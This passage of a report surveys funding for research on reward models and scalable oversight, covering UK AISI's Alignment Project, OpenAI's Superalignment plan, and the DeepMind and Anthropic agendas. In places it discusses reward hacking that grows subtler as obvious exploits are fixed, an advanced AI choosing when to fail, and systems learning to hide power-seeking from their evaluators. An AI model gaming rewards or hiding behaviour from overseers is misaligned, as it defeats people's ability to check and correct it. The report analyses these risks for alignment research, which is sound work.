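The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025, a few months after Open Philanthropy's call closed. The project pools money from governments, companies and philanthropists. Its research agenda has a separate section on reward models, in *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*. The institute asks for work on two obstacles: mistakes in the labels caused by the limits of human judgment (evaluator error), and mistakes the reward model makes when it generalises from those labels (fitting error). It lists the 2022 paper on overoptimization as suggested reading.

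One suggested project would adapt Anthropic's auditing exercise to reward models. Researchers would build a reward model with a hidden fault and challenge others to find it. Another would use sparse autoencoders or similar tools to detect when a reward model's scores disagree with evaluations not used in its training. The institute also wanted studies of reward models whose evaluators see only part of what an AI system did, which is close to the problem Lang and Forré analyse.

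AISI also asked for ways to supervise reward models on problems where human labels are expensive. It had in mind consistency training, which Jiaxin Wen and co-authors applied to language models in 2025. Without being given any correct labels, the method looks for a set of labels in which each is easy to predict from the others and none contradict each other. For instance, a model that labels one proof valid and another invalid can't also accept an argument that the two are either both valid or both invalid. On the tasks Wen and co-authors tried, the method worked almost as well as training on correct labels.

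Consistency training would save far more human effort than choosing comparisons cleverly if it worked on harder problems. But a set of beliefs can be consistent and wrong. The institute noted that Burns and colleagues had found consistency methods often gave reward models no useful signal. It also asked whether the method could correct a model that started out misaligned, and whether checking any limited set of related questions could make all of a model's answers consistent.

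AISI asked for theory on whether repeatedly fixing the faults developers find would produce increasingly complex reward hacking. Suppose a policy has learned 80 obvious ways to exploit its rewards and 20 subtle ones, and developers find and fix nine-tenths of the obvious ones but only a tenth of the subtle ones. Eight obvious exploits and 18 subtle ones remain. The total has fallen from 100 to 26, but the subtle share has risen from 20% to 69%. An answer would apply to human evaluators, AI graders and automatic checks.

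UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* also asks for a test of how well reward models judge research advice, with evidence that scores don't simply rise with computing power and training on verifiable rewards. If they did, researchers could mistake a more capable model for a better method of supervision. Other parts of the agenda cover the people who supply the labels. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* asks how to design evaluations that reduce systematic human errors, such as those caused by limited attention or moral blind spots.

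| Topic | Open Philanthropy, 2021 | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | UK AISI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness of reward models | Reward hacking, as a risk to measure | Only where human evaluators are mistaken | A section of its own |
| Fewer human judgments | As a way to compare methods | No area of its own | Where labels are expensive |
| Looking inside reward models | General interpretability only | General interpretability only | To detect reward hacking |
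| Better evaluators | One of four directions | Remedies for human mistakes; tests of oversight methods | Several sections |

The two funders wrote in the same year with access to the same research, so the differences in the last two columns are a reason not to treat either list as the view of the whole field. AISI did explain its selection, writing in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. That reason applies to the agenda as a whole and may not hold for every topic. The institute's introduction to the agenda, *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, admits that the agenda's detail is uneven, with many of its questions about scalable oversight and debate, and says the institute would also fund projects on problems it had not listed.

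The institute's own alignment team works mainly on the theory of oversight. In *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, its researchers explain why a low error rate is not enough. Learning theory can sometimes guarantee that a trained system fails in no more than a small fraction of cases, but it treats those failures as random, and a sufficiently advanced AI system might choose when to fail. A failure rate of one in a thousand is harmless if the failures are scattered across routine questions, but not if they all occur in the most important decisions.

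### Who received the money

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and chose 60, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then, new partners had raised the fund from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Divided evenly, the fund would provide about £450,000 per project.

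AISI described three of the 60 projects to show their range, and none is mainly about reward models. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. A group of economists is studying the incentives surrounding AI systems, and two Stanford researchers are working on a training algorithm with more predictable results. These examples show that a topic's place in the agenda did not determine what AISI publicised, but three are too few to show how the rest of the money was divided.

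Canada's contribution went to four of the projects. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that each will receive up to $165,000 a year.

When UK AISI announced the grants, it said that applications for another round would open that summer. It later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. The most detailed public request for research on reward models is therefore closed to new applicants for now.

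Other funders' recent calls are broader or concern different risks. Schmidt Sciences, the research foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, offered grants in two sizes, up to $1 million and from $1 million to more than $5 million. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* describes the subject as understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of advanced AI, which could include reward learning. The AI Safety Fund, which the industry's Frontier Model Forum helps run, held calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content, but not on making reward models more robust. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that 11 recipients received more than $5 million after those calls.

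### OpenAI's three stages

In OpenAI's alignment plan, published on 24 August 2022, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu set out three stages: training AI systems with human feedback, training them to help people evaluate, and training them to do alignment research. OpenAI's goal was a system aligned enough to help solve all the other alignment problems, which the company thought it could probably build without any fundamentally new ideas. People would gradually stop producing alignment research themselves and instead review what AI produced.

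Because RLHF comes first, it only has to work well enough to train assistants. The assistants then have to make people better evaluators, and those evaluators have to be good enough to judge research. A fault in human judgment at the first stage can survive into the last, as the UK institute's later paper on automated alignment argues.

One critic of the plan pointed out that OpenAI had not said how it would decide when it was safe to move to a more powerful assistant, or how it would keep the assistants from speeding up ordinary AI development at least as much as alignment research. By the critic's count, OpenAI then had about 100 researchers working mainly on making AI more capable and about 30 on alignment. If the assistants' time were divided in the same proportion, more than three-quarters of it would go to capabilities.

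In July 2023 OpenAI formed the Superalignment team to work on the last stage of the plan, building an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. In the announcement, OpenAI gave RLHF as an example of a technique that would not be enough, because it relies on people being able to supervise AI.

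The team's grants followed the same priorities. In December 2023, alongside the weak-to-strong paper by Burns and colleagues, OpenAI announced a $10 million programme with Eric Schmidt's support. It offered outside researchers grants of $100,000 to $2 million for work on weak-to-strong generalization, interpretability, scalable oversight and related subjects. Learning from poor labels was therefore near the top of the list, but making ordinary RLHF cheaper was not a headline topic.

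Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, less than a year after the team began, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. *Fortune* later reported that the team never received the promised 20%. Some of its research outlasted the team. In June 2024, for example, OpenAI published work belonging to the second stage of the 2022 plan, on a model that helps people find mistakes in code.

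Leike's complaint was about resources and priorities, so the episode provides little evidence about whether the research was worth doing. It does show that a laboratory's announcements can be a poor guide to what its researchers will be able to do. Outsiders can count papers and grants, but a promise about computing power is especially hard for them to check.

OpenAI has since funded outside research, including through its contribution to the UK fund. According to an estimate in the funder bulletin, the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in the company, will give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026. That programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models.

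In a 2026 policy statement, OpenAI said it would keep looking for technical solutions to alignment and monitoring, and would build defensive systems. It also promised to argue for compatible international approaches to measuring what AI can do, keeping it under human control, and deciding when development should slow or stop. It cited a call by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for "extreme caution" as machine intelligence rises rapidly and may begin to improve itself.

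Slowing down would give researchers more time to develop a good training signal, though it would not replace one. Deciding when to slow down may be hard, because people who can no longer judge an AI system's work may also struggle to judge the evidence about how dangerous the system is, particularly if AI helped produce that evidence.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's plans have changed less since its 2018 agenda, which centred on recursive reward modeling. The corresponding idea in its 2025 plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, is amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people judge an output as well as if they understood everything the AI system understands about it. Recursive reward modeling is now one of several possible methods for doing this, along with debate.

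The larger change is that less now depends on the idea. The 2018 agenda relied on a good reward to produce an agent that behaves well. The 2025 plan adds a second line of defence, with monitoring and access restrictions meant to limit the harm if training produces a misaligned model anyway. The company also said it chose techniques that fit into present training methods because powerful AI might arrive soon, so developers should be able to apply the safeguards quickly. That favours research that improves current reward learning, but such research could become outdated if training methods change.

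The company has also put people to work on this. Its main long-term safety team, which had a group for scalable oversight, reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% the year before and by another 37% so far that year. Besides studying oversight, the company used active learning to cut the number of labels needed tenfold, which is the kind of work Cotra had advised safety researchers to leave alone. This fits her advice quite well, because a company with products to train had its own reasons to pay for the work.

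In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, which several groups have used to break down a reward model's scores. The team explained that simpler probes had done better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar user prompts. The decision was about one tool and one kind of task, and the team continued with other interpretability research.

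In early 2025, Anthropic published a list of recommended research directions for people outside the company. Under scalable oversight, Anthropic asks how to train AI well when the evaluator makes systematic errors that a policy can exploit. It also recommends work on recursive oversight, on generalization from weak supervisors to strong models and from easy problems to hard ones, and on honesty. The list has headings for general research on how models reason and on monitoring their internal states, but none for cheaper human feedback or for interpreting reward models. Anthropic said it would like to see more work in the listed directions, and did not say that other topics were finished.

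Anthropic also hired Leike soon after he left OpenAI, and he said he would work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. The company's 2026 experiments with AI researchers, which began with weak-to-strong supervision, come from that programme. Anthropic contributes to the UK's Alignment Project as well.

Evan Hubinger, who had commented on Cotra's sandwiching proposal, now leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods. His November 2025 essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, explains why he is still worried even though he thinks most current models are fairly well aligned. He argues that developers have barely encountered the difficult parts of alignment yet. People can still read most of what models produce and notice when something is wrong, so success so far is weak evidence that supervision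 will work on systems whose output nobody can check.

Hubinger worries most about training on long real-world tasks, where a policy is rewarded for succeeding over weeks or months. Such training might favour systems that seek power or resources, because these help with almost any task. A better reward model could make that less likely if it recognised and penalised the behaviour. But it could also teach the system to hide the behaviour from whatever does the scoring, which would make evaluators less likely to notice it than they are now.
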